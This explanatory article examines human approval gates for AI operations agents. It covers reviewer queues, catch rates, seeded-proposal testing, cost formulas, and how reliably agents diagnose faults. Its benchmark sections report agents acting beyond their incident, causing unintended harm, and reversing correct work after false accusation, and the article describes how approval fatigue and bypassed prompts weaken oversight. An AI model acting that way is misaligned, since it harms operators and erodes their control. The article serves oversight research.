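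He and colleagues documented a company where the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Even so, the total time from first edit to merging increased, and reviews with written comments never regained their earlier speed. A team that forecasts only longer waits may therefore miss that overloaded reviewers also leave more requests unreviewed.

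Small changes in staffing or workload can greatly shorten the wait. With two equally fast reviewers sharing one queue, the average wait at 10.8 requests an hour falls from 45 minutes to about 75 seconds. Both must be available and authorized to approve, which in Azure SRE Agent requires the administrator role. Alternatively, exempting routine changes from approval shortens the wait for the remaining requests. If the exemption removes a third of requests, the single reviewer receives 7.2 an hour and the average wait falls to 7.5 minutes.

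### Slow approval and larger changes

Some people avoid burdensome processes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Guiding an agent is different from approving its actions, but an engineer faces a similar choice when they know a minor repair will need two messages and a half-hour wait. The approval log doesn't record these choices, but a team can look for signs of them in requests that expired unanswered and in small faults that return every week without anyone proposing a fix.

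Others save up their changes and ask for approval once. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, has studied this effect. It is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial-sector law with the same abbreviation.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined whether organisations required formal approval for significant changes from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board (a committee that accepts or rejects planned changes). Respondents whose organisations did were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46% to 60% of their changes failed. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower change failure rates.

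*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by members of the same programme, reached a similar result. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it reports that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate. The book used survey data from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

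DORA's proposed explanation is that waiting for approval makes releases larger. If a board meets once a week, engineers release a week's worth of edits together. A large release has more places where a fault can occur and affects more of the system when it fails, and the cause is harder to find. If the 14:00 checkout release had contained 20 unrelated edits, the agent would still have had to find the faulty one after tracing the slowdown to the release, and a rollback would also have removed the other 19. DORA says this can become a vicious cycle, in which managers respond to failures by adding more approvals, which cause more delay and larger releases.

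According to the report, the 2019 survey supported this explanation, but the report does not show how strong each link was. Recent evidence from AI-written code is less clear. He et al. found that the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for others, yet the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly across the company. That measure misses many defects and outages, so the decline does not refute the idea that larger changes fail more often. In the conference talk *Mean Time to WTF*, DORA's former leader Forsgren (2026) warns that AI is producing both more deployments and bigger changes.

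Almost 1,000 people, recruited through email lists, social media and personal contacts, each described their own organisation once in the survey. Such data can show that boards and slow delivery occur together, but not that boards cause the slowness. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failures. If failing organisations adopt boards, and the boards bring their failure rates down to normal, a survey would find no correlation between boards and failure rates even though the boards worked. The statistical model accounted for industry and company size, but an old and fragile system could lead to both a cautious board and slow releases.

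Another problem with the 2.6 figure is that some of the association is built into the measure. DORA grouped respondents partly by how long a change took to reach users, and waiting for a board directly lengthens that time. The result for failure rates doesn't have this problem, and it is consistent with separate research in Forrester's *The New Change Management*. There, sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability or lower change failure rates, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability.

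None of this is evidence against approval itself. DORA recommends a form of approval in which a colleague on the same team reviews each change, supported by automated tests. It objects to distant approvers, who add delay and may not understand what a change will do. An operations team can recreate the same problem with an agent if only a central group can approve its actions, or if engineers who dislike being asked let it bundle a week of routine maintenance into one request.

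### When waiting helps

Waiting for approval can be worthwhile if the approver knows something the agent does not, such as a change to the database layout that would make the checkout rollback harmful. Developers seem to value this chance to intervene. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

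Waiting can also prevent two changes from conflicting. Suppose the database team starts moving the shop's orders to a new server at 14:08. A rollback at 14:09 would restore code that writes to the old server, and new orders could go missing. Each change is reasonable alone, and the move may not appear in the checkout's logs. An engineer who has read the database team's announcement can hold the rollback or ask that team to pause the move. Similarly, DORA keeps a role for change boards in notifying teams of one another's plans and helping coordinate them.

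Reviewers appear to use some of the extra time well. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' pull requests that affected security took a median of 3.92 hours to review, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for others. The slower reviews came with more discussion and corrective feedback, but the study doesn't show how many faults the discussion prevented.

The benefit depends on someone opening the request. The engineer contributed no knowledge during the 11 minutes before she looked at the rollback, so only luck could have prevented a collision in that time. A team can find out which delays were useful by asking reviewers to give a reason whenever they change, postpone or reject a proposal. If most of the reasons are clashes with planned maintenance, the team could let the agent check the maintenance calendar before it requests approval.

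## Measuring what human approval catches

Reviewers' reasons for rejecting proposals show which problems they noticed. A team also needs to know how often reviewers approve harmful proposals. It can work this out from the catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that reviewers reject. If an agent makes ten harmful proposals in a month and reviewers reject four, the catch rate is 40%.

Companies more often publish the approval rate, which is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, which may well be true, but careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each receive 1,000 proposals and reject 30.

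| Reviewer | Harmful proposals received | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges well | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Is too cautious with a very good agent | 2 | 2 | 28 | 100% |
| Rarely looks closely at a poor agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |

All four have an approval rate of 97%. If b is the share of proposals that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer rejects, the approval rate is 1 − bc − (1 − b)f. The approval rate alone is not enough to work out b, c or f.

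Ordinary records show only part of how well reviewers catch bad changes. They show when reviewers approved a change that broke something, but a rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Measuring the catch rate directly requires giving reviewers proposals already known to be bad.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic tested human approval in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

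Testers caught the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers caught only six that it allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding a tester's check to the automated one would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

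Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% through. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands either kind of reviewer stopped in the experiment. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a fair comparison needs both the catch rate and the number of harmless commands stopped.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for building the automated reviewer. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the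 ones who clicked fastest from the start.

An engineer reviewing an operations agent might do better than these testers. She knows the system and will have to repair the damage if she approves a bad change, whereas a tester in an artificial environment loses nothing. An agent that proposes one rollback per incident also sends her far fewer requests than a coding agent, which can ask for permission hundreds of times a day.

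She might also do worse than the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands they saw were clearly dangerous. The engineer may be reading a command at 3 a.m., and a harmful infrastructure change often looks like a good one. For example, if the 14:00 checkout release changed the database layout, rolling it back would be disastrous, but the command would be identical to the one for a correct rollback.

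Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making automated review the default in a product it sells. Even so, it advises people in the same article to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic doesn't list the commands used in the study, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise. The study is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular operations team.

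### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people read the plans but approve individual requests without reading them. If so, an operations agent should ask for approval of a whole repair rather than each command.

But users may also have more reasons to reject a plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach before any work begins, so rejecting it wastes little effort. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer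 another. And those who ask for a plan may have intended to check the work anyway.

Users can turn off some prompts, which further complicates the comparison. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 3% describes only the prompts that users left on.

A fair test would show half the reviewers a harmful step within a plan and show the rest the same step in a single prompt. There is some reason to expect reviewers to catch it more often in the plan. An engineer who reads "restore the previous version, then check that customers can pay" might notice that nobody has checked the database layout, while a rollback command would show her little more than a version number.

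Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests.

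Developers who inspected diffs, which compare the old and new text, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to infrastructure and production settings without close review. The data are self-reported, and careful people may be more inclined to read diffs, but a diff does give the reviewer something specific to check.

### Change boards at financial firms

Organisations also have records of human approval from long before AI agents. In a 2021 review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their production systems in 2019. Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year. The FCA questioned whether the boards worked as a safeguard and suggested that many served more to coordinate changes, like "flight control", than to check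 them.

As with Claude Code, the catch rate can't be calculated from the approval rate. The firms deployed nearly 68,000 major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents. If every major change went to a board and boards approved exactly 90%, they rejected about 7,600. The published figures are then consistent with boards catching 74% of harmful changes (about 7,600 of 10,200), if every rejected change would have caused an incident, or none, if no rejected change would have.

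Boards can also prevent harm without rejecting anything. An engineer who expects difficult questions may run an extra test, prepare a better rollback or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. A board might therefore never reject a change because applicants prepare well, or because it approves applications without reading them.

The incident rates don't show whether board review prevents incidents. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, but firms classify changes as major and send them to the board because they are risky. Without a board, the rate for major changes might have been 6%, in which case review prevented more than a third of the incidents, or it might have been 3.8% anyway.

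Firms rush emergency changes through with less review, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident. The FCA suggests that an incident may already be open when engineers make an emergency change, so any further problem might not get its own record. People may also take particular care in an emergency, and many emergency changes may be small and familiar, such as restarting a process. The low rate doesn't support removing review from major changes.

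A better test would compare changes that narrowly qualified for board review with similar ones that narrowly missed it. The FCA did not make that comparison, and its incident totals need caution because the review gives 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. The review did find that firms with fewer incidents drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge when assessing changes. Firms at the FCA's workshops also wanted subject-matter experts to review proposals. A board whose members understand the payment database has at least some chance of spotting the problem with the checkout rollback.

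### Why people miss errors they are looking for

Psychologists and engineers have studied such failures since the 1980s as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence, and complacency, the tendency to monitor reliable machines less closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research, which also found that highly automated systems can leave people less able to step in. Research on security warnings, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that people can pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, although the design of the warning also matters.

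Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 programmers on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks per person, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

Most of those who failed had checked the code. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Only 40 of the 71 attempts included a check aimed at a risk in the task, and only 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the programmer saw the evidence but didn't realise what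 it meant.

A reviewer of infrastructure changes can make the same mistake. To check the checkout rollback, she might reopen the response-time graph and confirm that pages slowed down after the release. That supports the diagnosis but doesn't show whether the old code can read new orders. A log of her clicks would make the review look careful even though she hadn't checked for this problem.

The experiment also gives some evidence on how long vigilance lasts. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. When the next task contained a silent defect, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most a hint that a single success can undo the effect of a visible failure.

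Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their performance. Programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts that had a rating. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found something similar when 12 technology workers judged whether a web agent's answers were correct. An interface with clearer links to the evidence raised accuracy only from 73% to 77%, which could be chance. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Asking engineers whether they feel in control of an agent will therefore not show whether they catch its mistakes.

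### What better reviewers had

In some experiments, reviewers did much better when the request showed them more evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmful proposals. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the filename looks harmless, but the agent copied raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

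Operations agents can create the same problem. Deleting a backup may be harmless on its own but disastrous if the agent deleted the original ten minutes ago. The table shows the results for the four versions of the approval request, each used by 20 people.

| What the request showed | Catch rate | Harmless proposals rejected | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
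| The exact action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence seemed to help further, but that gain could be due to chance, and there was none when the harm depended on several steps in sequence. Better evidence also roughly doubled the decision time and led people to reject harmless proposals more often.

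Blocking good proposals matters most when they greatly outnumber bad ones. The Azure network that Malik describes is an example, with an assumed 3,000 proposals a day, of which 180 are wrong. If the rates in the table held there, replacing the shortest request with the best one would stop about 55 more wrong changes a day and block about 165 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong change does compared with a delayed repair.

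*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also reports a catch rate far above 13.6%. In one part of the experiment, 34 people with no software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by an everyday assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked these about 60% of the time. The requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved. Some of the overreach they allowed was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

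Asking less often did not improve these decisions. Another 44 people received only ten requests, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. They blocked 54% of the same seven actions. However, even 18 requests took only a couple of minutes, which is hardly long enough for approval fatigue to set in.

The contrast with Anthropic's result may be partly due to how common bad proposals were. Half of the proposals were bad in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and 39% were in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. People who have just rejected one proposal have a reason to read the next. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect, but Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation may dominate when harmful requests are rare.

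Expertise and feedback helped in the programming experiment. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After everyone saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people made about as many additional checks as before and targeted them better.

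People can also stop harmful actions they don't fully understand. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, sometimes working alone and sometimes supervising a recording of an agent. For 14 of the 16 designs, they avoided the manipulation at least as often when supervising as when alone. For bad defaults, such as a box already ticked to share personal data, 80% avoided the manipulation when supervising, compared with 33% when alone. This was partly due to the agent, which was the most cautious one the researchers had tested. But people often stopped it just because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even though they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. An operations team can use this by letting engineers reject a proposal that looks odd without having to prove it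 wrong.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had tampered with. People were more likely to notice something wrong when an alert interrupted them than when they only saw a notice at the start, though most missed the tampering either way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors and that people need to supervise it while it works. With an approval gate, the engineer can at least judge a change before it runs, but still needs evidence about the steps that led to the request.

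### Testing reviewers with seeded proposals

A team can measure its own catch rate by planting seeded proposals in the normal approval queue. These are requests that look harmful but cannot run. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt is a good model for this.

1. **Write the proposals.** Base them on the team's past incidents, such as a rollback to a version that cannot read new records, a restart of the wrong database, or a deletion aimed at a server with a similar name. Ask an engineer who won't be tested to confirm that each one would do harm and that the available evidence is enough to show it. Include obvious and subtle faults and report them separately. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.
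2. **Make approval harmless.** The gate should display the proposal with no command behind it, so that either button only records a decision. Try this on a test system first. As soon as the reviewer decides, tell her it was a test, so that she doesn't carry out the change by hand or act on a false diagnosis.
3. **Tell people that tests will happen.** Don't say when, and promise not to use the results to rank or punish anyone. A reviewer who fears punishment can protect herself by rejecting everything.
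4. **Keep the tests rare and spread them at random.** Include nights and the ends of long shifts, but don't plant a test during a serious incident. If one request in five is a trap, people will read more carefully than they normally do.
5. **Add harmless proposals.** Plant some good changes in the same format, and count how many the reviewers reject.
6. **Decide in advance what counts as a catch.** Rejecting the proposal, correcting it or asking a colleague for help could all count. Record unanswered requests separately, because the change never ran but nobody found the fault.
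7. **Record the circumstances.** Note how long the reviewer had the request open, which evidence she opened, how many requests she had already handled that shift, and why she decided as she did.

A handful of tests won't measure the catch rate precisely. For reviewers who catch exactly half, the table shows the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with that result.

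| Seeded harmful proposals | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 300 | 150 | 44% to 56% |

A team that handles 40 requests a week and plants one harmful proposal among them each week would need about seven months to complete 30 tests. Several teams with similar systems could pool their results. The intervals also assume that the tests are independent, so 30 tests of one engineer provide much weaker evidence about a team than three tests each of ten engineers.

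A reviewer who has just missed a planted fault will probably look harder at the next few requests, so her first test is the best guide to her usual attention. If the catch rate rises in later tests, the team should check whether it falls again after a month without them.

The team can use the same proposals to compare ways of requesting approval, for example by randomly assigning reviewers to see either the command alone or the command with the agent's earlier steps. It can also run the proposals through an automated reviewer and count the faults that only the person caught, only the automated reviewer caught, and neither caught.

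The catch rate then allows a rough estimate of how many real harmful changes the reviewers stop. Suppose the agent makes H harmful proposals in a year and reviewers catch a share c of them. They stop cH, and the remaining (1 − c)H run and do harm. If the team counts F harmful changes that ran after approval, then F = (1 − c)H, and the number stopped is

F × c / (1 − c)

With 20 such failures in a year, a catch rate of 50% implies that reviewers stopped another 20. At 13.6% they would have stopped about three, and at 75.8% about 63. A team with 40 requests a week reviews about 2,080 a year, which is about 660 for each harmful change stopped at the lowest rate, 104 at the middle rate and 33 at the highest. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to recognise as the planted ones. They are probably harder, because the engineers who wrote the tests already knew what was wrong, so reviewers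 likely stopped fewer than estimated.

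## Deciding which changes need approval

An approval gate that stops one harmful change in every 104 requests may be worth having for database deletions but not for restarts. Its value depends on how much damage the harmful change would have done and how much the other 103 reviews cost. To compare the two, a team has to express them in the same unit, usually money.

### The break-even calculation

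For one type of change, let

- p be the chance that a proposal is harmful,
- H the cost of the harm if it runs,
- c the catch rate,
- R the cost of one review,
- k the cost of the outage per minute, and
- D the delay in minutes that approval adds.

On average, approval prevents harm worth c × p × H per proposal and costs R + k × D. Ignoring good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject, a gate pays for itself when

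c × p × H > R + k × D

Dividing the right-hand side by c × p gives the break-even harm, above which approval is worth its cost. As an invented example, suppose 2% of proposals are harmful, a review costs $10, and approval adds 10 minutes to an outage that costs $100 a minute. Each approval then costs $1,010 during the outage and $10 otherwise.

| | Break-even harm at a 14% catch rate | Break-even harm at a 70% catch rate |
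|---|---|---|
| During the outage | $361,000 | $72,000 |
| No outage | $3,600 | $700 |

The lower catch rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers, and the higher one is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured with detailed requests. Delay makes up $1,000 of the $1,010, so the same change may need approval on a quiet afternoon but not during an outage. Faster approval also makes more changes worth reviewing. If the reviewer answers in one minute instead of ten, the break-even harm at a 70% catch rate falls from $72,000 to about $7,900.

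### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers faced the choice between acting and asking before operations agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was intermediate, LookOut asked her. If it was high, LookOut opened her calendar and filled in the appointment.

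To find the boundaries, Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wants the service and another if she doesn't, then weighted the two by their probabilities. Plotted against the probability that she wants the service, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. An unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted action, but having to answer a question first makes a wanted action slightly less valuable, so asking is best at intermediate probabilities. The boundaries depend on circumstances. For example, LookOut should act at a lower probability if the user is in a hurry.

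For an operations agent, doing nothing means dropping the proposal and leaving the engineer to find her own fix. Suppose a good rollback saves an hour of the $100-a-minute outage, or $6,000, while a harmful one costs $100,000. With a 70% catch rate and the same approval costs as before, the expected values are:

- Act: 6,000(1 − p) − 100,000p
- Ask: 6,000(1 − p) − 30,000p − 1,010
- Do nothing: 0

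The agent should act alone if p is below about 1.4%, ask if p is between 1.4% and 14%, and do nothing if p is higher. At a 14% catch rate, asking is never the best option, because the reviewer adds delay without making a doubtful proposal safe enough to run. The agent should then act if p is below about 5.7% and otherwise do nothing. LookOut didn't have this problem because its user knew whether she wanted a meeting, but an engineer who approves a rollback can be wrong about whether it is safe.

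### Wrong rejections and limited attention

Reviewers also reject good proposals. If they reject a share f of them, and each wrong rejection costs G, the gate pays for itself when

c × p × H > R + k × D + (1 − p) × f × G

If reviewers reject 10% of good proposals and each wrong rejection prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, the cost of each approval rises by 0.98 × 0.10 × $2,000, or $196. At a 70% catch rate, this raises the break-even harm from $72,000 to about $86,000.

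A wrong rejection can do harm beyond the delay if the agent responds badly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents falsely accused of a mistake damage correct work, for example by reversing a correct operational action or restoring an older, defective version. An engineer who rejects a sound fix as wrong should therefore check the agent's next proposal with extra care.

Each new gate also takes reviewers' attention from the existing ones. Suppose a team reviews 40 risky changes a week, 2% of which cause $100,000 of harm each if approved, and catches half of the harmful ones. It then adds approval for 60 minor changes a week, 2% of which would cause $2,000 of harm each. At the same catch rate, the new gate prevents $1,200 of harm a week for $600 of reviewing time, a net gain of $600. If the extra requests lowered the catch rate by even one percentage point, the added harm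 from risky changes would exceed that gain, and a drop from 50% to 45% would let through another $4,000 of harm a week.

The drop over a session in Anthropic's study was much larger, whatever caused it. A team that adds a gate should therefore measure the catch rate on its existing gates before and after.

### How often agents find and fix the fault

The hardest number to obtain is p. Published tests mostly measure how often agents diagnose or repair a fault correctly, and very few cover changes to production systems. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems. Only two could make changes, and neither had a controlled test of its results in production.

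Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the latest large comparison on diagnosis in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They screened 542 cases from eight public datasets, removed those with problems such as contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault, and sampled 90 of the remaining 348. In each case, the agent receives records from before and during a fault and must name the component that caused it. In a typical case, a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right.

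OpenAI's coding agent Codex ranked the right component first in 87% of cases with both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. With the smaller GPT-6 Luna, it averaged 69% over three runs, which ranged from 62% to 76%. With Luna, Codex and a second simple agent solved 32% to 36% of cases in some runs but not others, compared with 7% to 8% with Sol. A team that tests an agent only once on a weaker model may therefore get a misleading result.

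The best current rate could be higher than 87%, because the researchers couldn't afford to test several leading models, including Claude Fable. But real incidents could be harder than the test cases, because the screening removed cases with several faults or too little evidence.

Naming the faulty component is also easier than repairing it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 faults on running test systems and checked whether the systems recovered. With models from spring 2026, the agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the faults and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and whether unrelated disturbances occurred at the same time. They repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they had misdiagnosed.

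Agents sometimes succeeded after a wrong diagnosis because they recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, or because they kept trying until something worked. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a production system, each extra attempt would risk harm or require another approval request.

Agents did far worse when many faults overlapped. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with roughly six active at any time. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of them before then. A fixed set of rules with no language model did as well as the best agents. Some agents left users worse off than doing nothing would have, and up to 35% of an agent's actions affected services outside the incident it was working on. The workload was deliberately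 extreme and the models were cheap, so the results are weak evidence of how the best agents would perform on an ordinary day. Still, they suggest that a team should not assume accuracy on single faults will hold in a large outage.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

Many wrong diagnoses come from blaming something that happened at the same time as the fault but didn't cause it. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said that Claude was superb at searching logs but still struggled to tell causation from correlation. According to daily.dev's summary of a press report on the talk, Claude misdiagnosed a broken cache as a shortage of capacity. A cache stores results so that servers don't have to compute them again. When it breaks, the servers do more work and look overloaded. Adding servers might relieve the overload but wouldn't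 fix the cache.

An anomaly seen during an incident may have existed before it. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) analysed a banking system in which the memory-management logs of four servers looked abnormal in 82% to 87% of fault-free periods. When those logs looked abnormal during an incident, the server that wrote them was the cause only 8% to 15% of the time. An agent that doesn't check how the logs normally look could easily restart the wrong server.

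All the agents that Clark and colleagues tested tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the anomaly the agent was already pursuing.

The service at fault may also show no errors. In one case from Bi and colleagues, an online shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests and logged nothing unusual, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged hundreds of refused connections. Codex traced the problem to the inventory service, but two agents with more rigid procedures identified the cart service as the cause. One followed a procedure that did not include reading the logs, and the other examined only services that were still receiving requests.

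An agent can locate a fault correctly but explain it poorly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs and found that agents often named the right component without working out how the fault had spread. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic server or database problem. The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

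A poor explanation can lead to the wrong fix. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release gradually fills its memory. Restarting the service helps for a while, but the problem returns until someone rolls back the release. An agent that knows only that the payment service is at fault could propose either a restart or a rollback.

### From wrong diagnoses to harmful changes

The rate of wrong diagnoses is not the same as p. A wrong diagnosis often leads to a useless change, such as restarting a healthy process, and a correct one can still lead to a harmful change. Suppose an agent's diagnosis is wrong 13% of the time, as in the best results with Sol and Astra. If a fifth of the wrong diagnoses and 1% of the correct ones lead to harmful proposals, then

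p = 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.01 ≈ 3.5%

The one-fifth and the 1% are guesses, which a team would need to replace with figures from its own trials.

Tests that look directly for harmful actions give higher numbers, partly because researchers choose tasks where harm is likely. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that 10.6% of tool calls were unsafe overall but 21.5% in system administration, so an average across all work can understate the risk in operations. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed over 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing unintended harm. The researchers selected tasks to expose such harm, so the remaining 63% is not an estimate of p for everyday work. Still, the gap shows that a high completion rate is poor evidence of a low p.

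The wording of an instruction also affects how likely an agent is to change something it shouldn't. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine operations tasks with instructions of varying precision. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted changed something they shouldn't have in 9.6% of runs. When it used a phrase like "the old one", they did so in 75.1%. The models were small and older, but this risk is still easy to reduce. "Restart the checkout process on server 14" is a safer instruction than "restart the stuck one".

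### Where the calculation is weak

The formula works best for moderate losses that happen often enough to average out. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 would destroy a company's customer records and cost $20 million. The expected harm is $2,000 per deletion, and a reviewer who catches half of the destructive deletions prevents $1,000 of it. If approval costs $1,010 during an outage, autonomous mode is $10 cheaper under the formula. A very large company might accept that risk, but the first such loss would ruin a company worth $5 million. For changes that could end the business, the team should set a rule in advance instead of relying on an average.

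When p is unknown, the team can solve for the value at which approval breaks even, p = (R + k × D) / (c × H). If the harm would be $50,000 and the catch rate is 50%, the break-even value is 0.04% without an outage and about 4% during one that costs $100 a minute. Without the outage, approval is worth its cost whether p is 1% or 3%, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate. During the outage, an agent with a p somewhere between 1% and 10% could be above or below the break-even value, and a track record would help narrow the estimate.

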